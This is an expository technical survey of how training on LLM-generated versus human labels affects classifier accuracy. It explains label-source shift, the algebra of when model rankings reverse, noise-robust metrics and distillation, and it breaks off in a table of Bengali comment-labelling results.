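# Training on Synthetic Labels and Testing on Human Labels: Whether Accuracy Gains Transfer and Why Rankings Reverse

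## Synthetic labels, human labels and training targets

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples that are each paired with the right answer, called a label. People once supplied nearly all labels, but other models now supply many of them at a much lower price. Often the model that labels the training examples also labels the test examples.

Suppose a team that moderates comments on a news site trains two classifiers to sort comments into toxic and harmless. It trains classifier A on 100,000 comments labelled by a language model, and classifier B on a few thousand labelled by people. To choose between them, the team tests both on 1,000 held-out comments. Against the language model's labels, A gets 89% right and B gets 86%. People then label the same 1,000 comments and disagree with the language model on 100 of them. Against the human labels, A gets 83% right and B gets 88%. Neither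 classifier changed between the two tests. A's lead on the first test showed that it was better at predicting the language model's labels.

Those figures are invented. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison using German TikTok comments about immigration. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 comments for $28, while 3,800 human training labels cost $316. The researchers trained classifiers on each set, starting from the same four pretrained language models, and tested them all on human labels. GPT-5.2's labels produced the better classifier with three of the models, and the human labels did with the fourth. The source of the training labels is therefore not enough to decide which classifier to prefer.

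### Where labels come from

A synthetic label comes from a model, a simulation or an automatic rule, without a person judging the item. A human label comes from a person who judged the item. A label source is whoever or whatever produced a set of labels.

The most familiar source of synthetic labels is a large language model (LLM) prompted with descriptions of the categories. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the training comments and people labelled the test set.

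Other labels come from final outcomes. If a solution to a mathematics problem ends in the right answer, every step is labelled correct, even if the reasoning in it is unsound. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) used outcomes to train a predictor that estimates, from a language model's internal state partway through a problem, whether the model's final answer will be correct. GPT-4o mini graded the training answers for both language models studied and the test answers for one of them. People graded the other model's test answers and agreed with GPT-4o mini on 90.9% to 94.8% of them, depending on the problem set.

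Rules can also produce labels. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) describes a chain of lookups for labelling software vulnerabilities. One public catalogue lists types of weakness, a second links them to attack patterns, and a third links the patterns to techniques that attackers use. No expert has checked the resulting label against the vulnerability itself. The researchers compared these labels with expert-made ones and used only the expert-made labels for training.

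In simulation, the label often exists before the input. For example, a program that draws a human figure already has the coordinates of every joint. For reasoning tasks, a model instead completes a partial solution many times, and the share of completions that succeed becomes the partial solution's label.

Human labels can also be partly synthetic, because many projects show annotators an LLM's suggestion and ask them to approve or correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared labels made this way with labels from people who saw no suggestion, and found that LLMs scored significantly higher against the assisted labels. A test set of approved suggestions therefore overstates the accuracy of the model that made the suggestions, and possibly of any model trained on its output.

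### Training targets, teachers and students

A training target is what developers train a model to predict. It depends on whose labels they use and in what form, so two models can learn from the same people's labels and have different targets. Suppose six people look at a badly written digit, and four see a 1 and two see a 7. The hard label is the single class 1, while the soft label keeps the split, with two thirds for 1 and one third for 7. A filtered target drops some items, such as those on which three LLMs disagree. A pairwise target records which of two outputs is better, without grading either.

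A model that supplies labels is called the teacher, and a model trained on those labels is called the student. Students learn their teacher's faults along with its skill. *CHSM8* (2026), a project on a chess model that follows written descriptions of playing style, trained a student to write these descriptions using examples from a larger Gemma model. A student trained on all of the teacher's output reproduced its 4.5% rate of contradicted labels. Training only on sets of labels without a contradiction lowered the rate.

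### What changes when the labeller changes

P(X) describes how often each input X occurs, and P(Y given X) describes which labels Y a given input receives. In label-source shift, P(X) stays the same but P(Y given X) changes, as happens if the news site's team keeps its comments and replaces the labeller. The shift can occur between training and test data, as in *ToxiREX*, or between two test sets, as when the team paid people to relabel its 1,000 comments.

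Statisticians have an older and broader name for it, concept shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2025) defines this as a change in P(Y given X) while P(X) stays the same. Its example is news articles, which count as local or world news depending on where the newspaper is. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) calls it annotation shift when it is caused by differences in how people label, as when one hospital employs senior radiologists and another employs trainees.

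| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-source shift | P(Y given X) | P(X) | People replace a language model as labellers of the same comments |
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | A sentiment classifier trained on posts from one platform is used on another |
| Label shift, or prior probability shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | A model trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people is used on the general population |

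The term "label shift" can be confusing. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of language research, uses it when the same example has contradictory labels, including when annotators disagree, which we call label-source shift here. Changing the labeller usually also changes the overall share of each label, which adds to the confusion. In Yue and Vance (2026), *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flags 22% of 1.25 million news comments as toxic, while the majority vote of crowd raters flags 7.6%, so P(Y) is nearly three times as high under the model's labels. But the model and the raters also label different kinds of comments as toxic, so only rescaling the share of positives would not correct the labels.

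Label-source shift also cannot be detected from the inputs alone. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a world in which every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat" while the pictures stay the same, so nothing computed from the pictures could reveal the change. A team can look for covariate shift by comparing old inputs with new ones, but to find label-source shift somebody has to label items again. Castro and colleagues similarly conclude for medical images that, without assumptions about how the labelling changed, the remedy is to recalibrate the labels or redo some of them.

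### Synthetic labels and synthetic inputs

"Synthetic data" often means that a model wrote the inputs as well as the labels. In Ashok and May (2024), *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, GPT-3.5 received a passage and wrote both a claim about it and a label for whether the passage supports the claim. For question answering, it wrote the questions and answers. On human-made test sets, replacing up to 90% of the human training data usually lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last tenth lowered it a lot. This result does not isolate the effect of the labels. The generated questions were longer than the human ones, and the generated text copied more wording from the passages, so both P(X) and P(Y given X) had changed.

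The same difficulty in separating causes arises with images. In *When Does Synthetic Pose Data Help?*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to locate body joints on generated pictures, using another model's output as the labels. On real photographs, it scored 0.449 on a standard precision measure, while a model trained on real photographs scored 0.746. The gap may come from the pictures, the labels or the amount of data, since the real training set held 1,589 images and the generated one held 479.

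This section covers synthetic labels on real inputs, a cleaner case because the inputs stay fixed while the labels change. Experiments with artificial inputs can also meet that condition. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) used images of digits that a neural network had blended to look ambiguous, and whose labels came from an existing digit classifier. When people labeled the same images again, the majority label changed on about a third of them.

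### Two questions

Let G_S be A's accuracy minus B's on synthetic labels, and let G_H be the same difference on human labels. The first question is how much, if any, of the gain on synthetic labels also appears on human labels. That share is G_H divided by G_S. The second question is whether the training target that gives higher accuracy on synthetic labels also does so on human labels, which requires only that G_H and G_S have the same sign.

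Suppose A scores 90% and B 80% on synthetic labels, while on human labels A scores 76% and B 75%. The order is the same, but A's lead has shrunk from ten points to one. A team that picked A still chose correctly, but with 1,000 test items a one-point lead could easily be luck. The gain cannot carry over if the order reverses, because A then scores lower than B on human labels.

The gain can also stay the same when both scores are much lower on human labels. If A falls from 90% on synthetic labels to 75% on human labels, and B falls from 80% to 65%, A still leads by 10 points.

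On the ambiguous digits, the accuracy gain from training on synthetic labels did not transfer to human test labels, and the ranking reversed. For images on which annotators gave different answers, LeNet, a small image network, scored 88.0% on synthetic test labels when trained on synthetic labels and 59.4% when trained on human soft labels. On human test labels, the scores were 56.3% and 65.1%, respectively, so the network trained on synthetic labels went from leading by 28.6 points to trailing by 8.8. Pavlovic and colleagues chose simple digits and small networks on purpose, and they warn against assuming that photographs or text would behave the same way.

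### Reading the scores

Most of the measures can be calculated from one small table of outcomes. Suppose people label 100 comments and call 20 of them toxic. A classifier flags 25 comments, including 15 of those 20. It has therefore made 10 false alarms, missed 5 toxic comments and correctly passed 70 harmless ones.

Suppose 20 of 100 comments are toxic, and a classifier flags 25 comments, 15 of which are toxic. Accuracy is the share of all comments it classifies correctly, 85 of 100, or 85%. A classifier that never flags anything would reach 80%, so accuracy can be misleading when one class is rare. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. It is low if either one is low, so the classifier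 that never flags anything gets an F1 of 0. Some studies report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. The harmless class has an F1 of 0.90 here, so macro-F1 is about 0.78.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers, corrected for chance. It equals (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Here the classifier is one labeller and the people are the other. Their observed agreement is 0.85. By chance, both would flag a comment with probability 0.25 × 0.20 and both would pass it with probability 0.75 × 0.80, so the expected agreement is 0.65. Kappa is then 0.20 / 0.35, or 0.57. Kappa depends on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* also describes a version in which each labeller tosses a fair coin, which gives 0.70 for the same comments.

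Calculating kappa requires a count of the items that both labellers rejected, which some tasks don't have. In *Auto-Features* (2026), annotators marked the stretches of text in car adverts that mention a feature, correcting a first pass by Google's Gemini. The stretches they left unmarked can't be counted, so the project reports agreement as F1 instead, which was 84.7% among three annotators.

A more serious limit is that kappa counts disagreements without regard to where they fall. Yue and Vance found that Haiku tends to mistake the word "you" for hostility, flagging 12% of non-toxic comments without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. Replies deeper in a thread address people more often, so Haiku's labels show toxicity rising with depth, while the crowd's labels show it falling slightly. Kappa did not reveal this problem. When each model flagged as many comments as the crowd did,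 Haiku's ratings agreed with the crowd better than those of Google's Gemma 3 (kappa 0.31 against 0.26), but Gemma's labels got the direction of the trend right and Haiku's did not.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings. Suppose synthetic labels rank four models A, B, C, D and human labels rank them B, A, C, D. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs of models and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Swapping C and D instead would also give 0.67, but A would still rank first. Two rankings with a high tau agree on most pairs, but they may still disagree about which model is best, and that is the choice a team has to make.

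### What kinds of evidence there are

Theory can establish what must be true of any reversal, but not how often real labels meet the conditions for one. For example, it can show that a reversal must come from the disputed items, which are the test items on which the two label sources differ.

Rescoring means keeping the trained models fixed and replacing only the test labels, which Pavlovic and colleagues call an evaluation label shift. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) did this on 1,638 items with an automatic method for grading answers to open questions, and the agreement barely changed. The tau between the method's ranking and the labels' ranking was 0.55 with synthetic labels and 0.57 with human labels. Rescoring directly measures how much a score depends on the source of the test labels, but it doesn't show what the same model would have learned from different training labels.

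That takes a controlled training experiment, in which the test stays fixed and only the training labels change (Pavlovic and colleagues call this a "training target shift"). The control is often imperfect. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a study of matching company reports to accounting rules, trained on either 1,616 pairs that people had validated or 4,930 pairs on which several LLMs agreed. Training on human labels gave better results on rules that had appeared in training, and training on LLM labels gave better results on new ones, but the confidence intervals overlapped throughout. Because the LLM set was about three times as large, the comparison can't separate the effect of the labels' source from the effect of their number. Hakimi and colleagues addressed this problem by adding a run with 3,800 labels from each source.

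The most informative design trains models on both synthetic and human labels and tests each model on both. *CHSM8* explains that a score shows how much a model can learn from a label source when the training and test labels both come from it. Testing on the other source shows whether what the model learned carries over to another labeller or consists partly of the first labeller's habits.

In an evaluation campaign, many teams submit systems, and both people and an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade outputs) assess the results. Comparing the two sets of assessments can show whether the systems rank in the same order under both kinds of judge. But because the systems differ in design, data and size as well as in training target, it is seldom possible to determine why a system's rank changed.

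## Theory: when a change of labels reverses a ranking

Replacing the labels on a test set affects a model's score only on the items whose labels change, because on every other item the model is right under both sets of labels or wrong under both. The condition for two models to switch ranks follows from this with a little algebra.

### The reversal condition

Take a task with two classes. Let d be the share of test items that are disputed, a the model's accuracy on the agreed items, and b the share of disputed items on which the model's answer matches the human label. With only two classes, an answer that misses the human label on a disputed item has to match the synthetic one, so the model matches the synthetic label on the remaining 1 − b. Its two scores are therefore

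human-label accuracy = (1 − d)a + db

synthetic-label accuracy = (1 − d)a + d(1 − b)

Now compare models A and B, writing Δa for A's a minus B's, and Δb for A's b minus B's. Subtracting B's accuracy from A's gives A's lead on each set of labels:

G_H = (1 − d)Δa + dΔb

G_S = (1 − d)Δa − dΔb

The agreed items contribute the same amount to both leads. The disputed items contribute equal and opposite amounts. If the agreed term is the larger in size, it sets the sign of both leads and the order stays. If the disputed term is larger, the two leads have opposite signs. So the models swap places exactly when

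d|Δb| > (1 − d)|Δa|

and whichever model matches the human label on more of the disputed items is then the winner on human labels.

Suppose 15% of the test items are disputed, and the two models perform as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on agreed items (a) | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Share of disputed items matching the human label (b) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy on synthetic labels | 88.5% | 80.8% |
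| Accuracy on human labels | 79.5% | 83.8% |

The agreed items give A 76.5 points and B 74.8 on either set of labels. The disputed items add 12 points to A's score and 6 to B's on synthetic labels, but 3 and 9 on human labels. The disputed term, 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.060, is more than three times the agreed term, 0.85 × 0.02 = 0.017, so A's lead of 7.7 points on synthetic labels becomes a deficit of 4.3 on human labels. With these values of a and b, the order would reverse at any d above about 4.8%.

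In this example A is better on the agreed items and B on the disputed ones, but a ranking can also reverse when one classifier is better on both. This happened with the two comment classifiers from the news site, where 100 of the 1,000 comments were disputed. Their scores imply that A was right on 810 of the 900 agreed comments and matched the human label on 20 of the disputed ones, while B was right on 820 agreed comments and matched the human label on 60 disputed ones. A came first on the synthetic labels only because it matched the language model's label on 80 disputed comments and B did so on 40.

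The condition also implies that a comparison between two models is fragile when they are equally accurate on the agreed items, because Δa is then zero and any difference in b reverses their order.

### A lead above 2d cannot reverse

Subtracting one lead from the other gives G_S − G_H = −2dΔb. Since b is a share, Δb lies between −1 and 1, so changing the labels can move the lead by at most 2d. A model that leads by more than 2d on one set of labels therefore also leads on the other. In the worked example, 2d is 30 points and A's lead was 7.7, so the bound could not rule out a reversal. A shift of the full 2d would require A to match the synthetic label on every disputed item and B to match the human label on every one.

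With more than two classes, a model can miss both labels on a disputed item. If the human label is "dog" and the synthetic label is "wolf", the model might answer "fox". The share of disputed items on which it matches the synthetic label is then no longer 1 − b. If we call that share c, G_S becomes (1 − d)Δa + dΔc. The bound is the same for any number of classes. Changing the labels can change whether a model is right only on the disputed items, so its accuracy moves by at most d. At worst, one model falls by d while the other rises by d, which again moves the lead by 2d. Disputed items on which both models miss both labels don't change the lead.

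The bound also gives the minimum share of test labels that must change to produce a given shift in the lead. On the ambiguous digits of Pavlovic and colleagues, the lead of the network trained on synthetic labels moved by 37.4 points, so at least 18.7% of the test labels must have changed.

A large d makes a reversal possible but not certain. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared two pools of human annotators who had judged the same pairs of model outputs. On 29.8% of the items, the majority in one pool preferred the opposite output to the majority in the other. Yet both pools' labels ranked six models in the same order (Kendall's tau = 1). For the order to stay the same, switching pools must have raised each model's score on some disputed items about as much as it lowered it on others, or at least changed the scores too little to close the gap between neighbouring models. The study also found that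 the same amount of disagreement would change a ranking of ten models with probability 0.86. A longer ranking has more neighbouring pairs, and the order changes if even one close pair swaps places.

### Uniform random errors keep the order

The difference between the two values of b depends on what kind of errors the synthetic labeller makes. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) describes label-source shift by treating the human label as correct and the synthetic label as a possibly corrupted copy. The corruption can range from random errors to a detailed pattern of mistakes.

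Suppose the labeller flips each label with probability r, whatever the item. These random errors do not change the ranking of models as long as r is below one half. A model with human-label accuracy h is marked correct when it is right and the label stays the same, with probability h(1 − r), or when it is wrong and the label flips, with probability (1 − h)r. Its accuracy on the labeller's labels is the sum, r + (1 − 2r)h. The gap between any two models is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2r, which is positive, so their order stays the same. With r = 0.2, human-label accuracies of 90% and 80% become 74% and 68%.

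The reversal condition leads to the same result. Random flips make the disputed items a random sample of the test set, so a model matches the human label on them as often as it does elsewhere. Therefore b = a and Δb = Δa, and the condition reduces to r > 1 − r.

A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance, so detecting it takes a larger test set, but the labels don't systematically move one model above another. The simulations in *STABLEVAL* (2026), a study of how to combine annotators' labels, are consistent with this. Even when up to 40% of the simulated annotators were adversarial, every method tested kept its ranking accuracy above 98.8%. The rankings were more sensitive to noise when the systems were close in quality.

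### Error rates that differ by class

Real labellers rarely make every kind of error equally often. A cautious language model, for example, might miss many toxic comments but almost never flag a harmless one. Suppose a labeller is given 500 toxic comments and 500 harmless ones. It marks a random 40% of the toxic comments as harmless and makes no other mistakes. Model A catches 90% of the toxic comments and correctly passes 80% of the harmless ones, while Model B catches 70% and passes 90%.

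| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True-positive rate | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| True-negative rate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy on human labels | 85% | 80% |
| Accuracy on synthetic labels | 69% | 72% |

On the 500 toxic comments, A now gets credit for 270 of the 300 that kept their label and 20 of the 200 that lost it, for a total of 290. B gets credit for 210 and 60, for a total of 270. This shrinks A's advantage on toxic comments from 100 to 20. B's advantage on harmless comments is still 50, since the labeller made no errors there. In general, errors at rate ρ in a class multiply the models' difference on that class by 1 − 2ρ, so error rates that differ between classes change how much each class counts in the comparison. Here the ranking reverses once the labeller misses more than a quarter of the toxic comments.

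This result seems to contradict a theorem by Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*. They assume that the chance of a label error depends only on the true class and that the right label is still the most common one in each class. They prove that a perfect classifier then gets the highest possible accuracy on the noisy labels, which is 1 minus the error rate, and conclude that a noisy validation set is reliable for choosing a model. The toxic-comment example meets both assumptions, since 60% of toxic comments keep their label, but the worse model still ranks first.

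This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the maximum noisy score and not the order of imperfect models below it. Chen and colleagues also prove a bound for models that score close to the maximum. A model's error on the true labels is at most its shortfall from the maximum noisy score, divided by the smallest margin by which a right label beats a wrong one. In the example, the maximum is 80% and the smallest margin is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. B falls short by 8 points and A by 11, so their true error rates are at most 40% and 55%. The actual rates are 20% and 15%, so the bound is correct but far too loose to rank the two models. It would be informative for a model scoring 79%, whose true error would be at most 5%.

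Changing the metric gives stronger protection. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, studied the balanced error, which is the average of a classifier's error rates on the two classes. Let α be the share of items labelled positive that are truly negative, and β the share labelled negative that are truly positive. They prove that, for every classifier,

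corrupted balanced error = (1 − α − β) × clean balanced error + (α + β)/2

provided that α + β is below 1 and that the errors within a class fall at random. This is a straight line again, with the same slope and intercept for every model, so the order can't change. On the synthetic labels in the example, A is right on 90% of the 300 comments labelled toxic and 60% of the 700 labelled harmless, for a balanced accuracy of 75.0%. B is right on 70% and 72.9%, which averages to 71.4%. A stays ahead, as it does on the human labels, by 85% to 80%.

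The same linear relation holds for AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive item higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Menon and colleagues also prove that balanced error is essentially the only weighted sum of the two error rates with this property under every corruption of this type. Plain accuracy has it only in special cases, such as when the flip rates are equal in both classes.

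### Errors that a model shares with the labeller

All these guarantees assume that a labeller's chance of error depends only on the item's true class. Language models violate this assumption. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that LLM judges have substantial rates of false positives and false negatives and can perform unevenly across an evaluation set. Yue and Vance found a clear case in Haiku, which tends to mistake the word "you" for hostility, and another model can learn the same error.

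A model that makes the same mistakes as the labeller is marked correct on them when it is tested on the labeller's labels. In the extreme case, a student that reproduces its teacher exactly has a b of 0. If 15% of items are disputed, this student scores 100% on the teacher's labels and 85% on human labels. A second model that is right on 90% of the agreed items and 90% of the disputed ones scores 90% on human labels, but only 78% on the teacher's. The student therefore leads by 22 points on the teacher's labels but trails by 5 on human labels.

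Using balanced error does not prevent the reversal. In the first worked example, suppose the disputed items are split evenly between the classes and each model has the same a and b in both classes. Balanced accuracy then equals ordinary accuracy under either set of labels, so the ranking still reverses.

Training and test labels can also share errors when no model supplied them. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets, including ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Crowd workers checked the flagged labels. The researchers then ranked 34 existing ImageNet models on the photographs whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, came first on the original, wrong labels and 29th on the corrected ones.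 ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. The models had never seen these test labels, so the larger ones must have learned the pattern of errors elsewhere, most plausibly from similar errors in the training set.

On the full test set, however, correcting the labels left the ranking largely unchanged. The corrected photographs made up only 2.9% of the set, so even a big difference in b had little effect. Northcutt and colleagues then raised that share by removing correctly labelled photographs at random. Once the share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

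The way labels were chosen for correction may exaggerate the effect. The algorithm used a ResNet-50's predictions to find suspicious labels, and a correction counted only if most workers chose the label the algorithm had proposed. This favours networks that resemble ResNet-50, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second place on the corrected photographs.

Rankings can also change on a full test set. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examined systems that turn English questions into database queries. Rankings before and after the researchers corrected the benchmark's annotations were only weakly correlated. The paper's lists of changed verdicts illustrate the reversal condition. The corrections changed 26 of CHESS's answers from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. For another system, SFT CodeS-15B, they changed 9 from wrong to right and 13 from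 right to wrong. On nine questions, the two systems' verdicts changed in opposite directions.

Collecting labels from more models doesn't solve the problem if the models make the same mistakes. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that there are limits on how well judges' scores alone can determine the true ranking of models, and that averaging over judges cannot remove these limits. Overcoming them requires information from outside the judges.

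### What a student learns from wrong labels

Wrong labels harm training and testing differently. A test counts each label separately, while a student learns what many labels have in common. With enough data and flexibility, a student trained to minimise squared error learns the average label for each input, and random errors mostly cancel in that average.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem of eight possible inputs, where each training label is wrong with probability one quarter. In their sample of eight training examples, the best-fitting classifier matched every label, including the wrong ones, and its accuracy on the true labels was 75%. With 32 examples, most inputs had several labels, and the best-fitting classifier followed the majority for each input. It matched 75% of its training labels and 100% of the true labels.

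Let η be the probability that a person would label a given input positive. If the labeller flips human labels at rate r, the average label for that input is r + (1 − 2r)η. When r is below one half, this average is above one half exactly when η is. A student that learns the average will therefore choose the same class as one trained on human labels, and it can be more accurate than the labeller. Experiments in which weak models label data for stronger ones test how far this result holds for real labelling errors.

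Uneven error rates shift the cut-off. If the labeller misses 40% of positives, the average label is 0.6η, which exceeds one half only when η is above 0.83. The student then flags only the comments that nearly everyone would call toxic. Menon and colleagues show that moving the threshold on the student's output, here from 0.5 to 0.3, corrects this. They also show that using the share of positives in the corrupted training data as the threshold can give a low balanced error even when the error rates are unknown. When they flipped 20% of the positive training labels and 40% of the negative ones and tested on clean labels, balanced error rose from 3.6% to 4.1% on handwritten digits and from 6.9% to 10.5% on a smaller dataset of spam email.

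Systematic label errors don't cancel as data grows. If a teacher wrongly labels a certain kind of comment toxic every time, another million labels only make the student more certain that such comments are toxic. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) analyzes label-source shift in which one linear function produces the real labels and another produces the synthetic ones. Let δ be the difference between the two functions and p the share of training examples with synthetic labels. As the amount of data grows with p fixed, the errors due to limited training and random noise vanish, but an error of order p²‖δ‖² remains, where ‖δ‖² measures how far apart the two functions' predictions are.

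A case with one feature shows where the p² comes from. If the true slope is 1.0 and the teacher's slope is 1.2, a student trained on equal numbers of human and synthetic labels learns the average slope, 1.1. Its slope is off by p times the teacher's error, and squaring that gives p². Adding synthetic labels to a fixed number of human ones raises p and moves the student's slope towards 1.2. Li and Zou prove that a student trained first on synthetic labels and then on real ones avoids the permanent error, because the synthetic labels determine only where the second stage starts. That stage still needs enough real data to undo what the student learned from the teacher.

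Synthetic labels can still be the better choice when human labels are scarce. For linear models, *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) divides a student's expected error into a bias from systematic label errors and a variance from random ones. More data reduces only the variance. Suppose the variance is 10 divided by the number of training labels, whether they are human or synthetic. Suppose also that the teacher's predictions are off by 0.1 at every input, which gives a squared bias of 0.01. The expected squared errors are then as follows.

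| Training labels | Error against human labels | Error against synthetic labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 synthetic | 0.0102 | 0.0002 |
| 500 human | 0.0200 | 0.0300 |
| 2,000 human | 0.0050 | 0.0150 |

The synthetic training set always beats the human-labeled one when the test labels are also synthetic, because the test shares the teacher's bias. When the test labels are human, it beats a training set of 500 human labels but loses to one of 2,000. The break-even point is about 1,000 human labels, and using five million synthetic labels would hardly change it. Whether the teacher is a good choice therefore depends on how many human labels a team can afford.

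A similar limit holds outside linear models. *From Ambiguity to Action* (2026) proves that when a student is trained on another model's predicted labels, the student's excess error is at most a multiple of the error in those labels plus a term for limited data. Only the second term shrinks as the training set grows. The label error counts twice, much as d does in the 2d bound, because wrong labels can make the chosen classifier look better than it is and the best available classifier look worse. A student may do much better than this upper limit, as it does when the label errors are random.

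The direction of the errors matters more than their number. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from image generation. When comparing two pictures, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL tends to favour a coherent scene and a consistent style, while people give more weight to photographic realism. Training an image generator on Qwen's choices as if people had made them can shift its output towards Qwen's preferences.

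Random errors can also become systematic when models label data for their own successors. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) analyses a learner that repeatedly retrains on a growing mix of natural labels and labels from its earlier versions, each time choosing the rule with the fewest training errors. If the learner misclassifies an input by chance, every label it then produces for that input repeats the mistake, and it recovers only when natural labels for the input outnumber its own. If more than half of new labels come from the model, then with positive probability it never recovers.

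### When soft targets help

A soft label removes some of the randomness before training starts. For the badly written digit that two thirds of people read as a 1, a hard label from one randomly chosen person has a variance of 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.22. The soft label of 0.67 has the same average without this variance. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) reviews earlier proofs that training on the true class probabilities instead of single classes lowers the variance of the training loss and so helps the student generalise. Training on a teacher's probabilities has this benefit only to the extent that they are close to the true ones.

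Averaging several answers from the teacher has a similar effect. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) proves for linear regression that, with k answers per input, both the noise in the labels and the variation between students fall in proportion to 1/k. But the average approaches the teacher's typical answer, even if people would disagree with it. If people would call a comment harmless and the teacher typically rates it 0.9 for toxicity, the average of a hundred answers will still be about 0.9.

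Soft labels can limit the damage when the teacher is wrong but unsure. For example, a training set might contain three nearly identical comments that people consider harmless, one with a human label of 0 and two that the teacher rates 0.55. A student that averages the three gets 0.37 and correctly passes such comments. With hard labels, the teacher's two ratings become 1s, the average is 0.67, and the student flags the comments. If the teacher is confidently wrong and rates the two comments 0.95, the soft labels average 0.63 and the student makes the same mistake.

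Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, analyse soft matching, in which a student learns to reproduce its teacher's numerical outputs. Soft matching can beat training on the original data because the teacher has already smoothed out the noise, but it also passes on the teacher's systematic errors. In one demonstration, they gave a neural network with 128 hidden units three deliberately limited teachers: a few shallow decision trees, an over-smoothed curve and a network with only 10 hidden units. The student tended to reproduce each teacher's characteristic distortions, although it was flexible enough to fit a better curve.

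They also consider a class of smooth regression models in which the teacher has a fixed bias and receives a different mix of inputs from the student. They prove that if the student matches the teacher's outputs, its error stays above a constant at any sample size. The student can reach the best achievable error rate if the same teacher instead estimates the student's mistakes on examples with real labels.

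## One model scored against both kinds of label

*Auto-Features* trained a student model to find mentions of car features in adverts. The student's F1 was 68.4% on adverts that an LLM had labelled and 55.2% on adverts that people had labelled.

The student is a Qwen model with four billion parameters, and its teacher is Google's Gemini. The student receives a car advert and the name of one of the roughly 150 features in the manufacturer's catalogue for that car. It must pick out the words that mention the feature, or answer that there are none. An answer counts as a hit only if it covers exactly the right words.

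### What the 13-point gap contains

The two scores come from different adverts, 111 labelled by Gemini and 210 by humans, so the 13.2-point gap combines a change of labeller with a change of adverts. The researchers adjusted for each set's mix of frequent and rare features and found that the mix accounted for only about one point of the gap. A set with more rare features would lower the student's score whoever labelled it, because the student does much worse on features it rarely saw in training. On the human-labelled adverts, it scored 78.5% on features with at least 50 positive training examples and 43.2% on features with none.

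The adverts may also differ in other ways. The project dropped human-labelled adverts in which annotators had left many mentions unmatched, so the remaining ones are not a random sample. The researchers also used the 111 Gemini-labelled adverts to choose which version of the student to keep. This biases the 68.4% upward, though probably only slightly, because they had just three versions to choose from.

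In both sets of labels, people marked the mentions after a first pass by Gemini. The sets differ in who matched each mention to the catalogue and in how many features were on offer. People chose from a list of about 16, while Gemini chose from as many as 100 for most of its labels. Any catalogue feature not matched to any mention counts as absent from the advert. If the right feature was missing from the annotator's list, the human label is "absent" even though the annotator could not have chosen it. Some of the gap may therefore come from the annotation tool.

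Gemini's own labels scored 70.2% against the human labels, 15 points above the student. That difference overstates what the student lost in training, because Gemini received the mentions that people had marked and only had to match them to features, while the student also had to find the mentions. A student that copied Gemini's labels perfectly would score 100% against them and 70.2% against the human labels, a gap of almost 30 points. A student that copies Gemini more closely can therefore have a wider gap between its two scores and still score higher on both sets of labels.

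*Auto-Features* tested only this student on both label sources, so the result doesn't show whether changing the labeller would reverse the ranking of two models.

### When human labels raise the score

Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, found that some scores rose and others fell when models were tested on human labels instead of LLM labels. They had four LLMs label more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm, with instructions to answer Other, Neutral or No when unsure. They trained student models on LLM labels, then scored some of the best ones on 500 comments against both human labels and labels from Anthropic's Claude.

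| Task | Model | Accuracy, Claude's labels | Accuracy, human labels | Macro-F1, Claude's labels | Macro-F1, human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38% | 54% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Topic | RemBERT | 39% | 58% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Topic | BanglaBERT | 37% | 58% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
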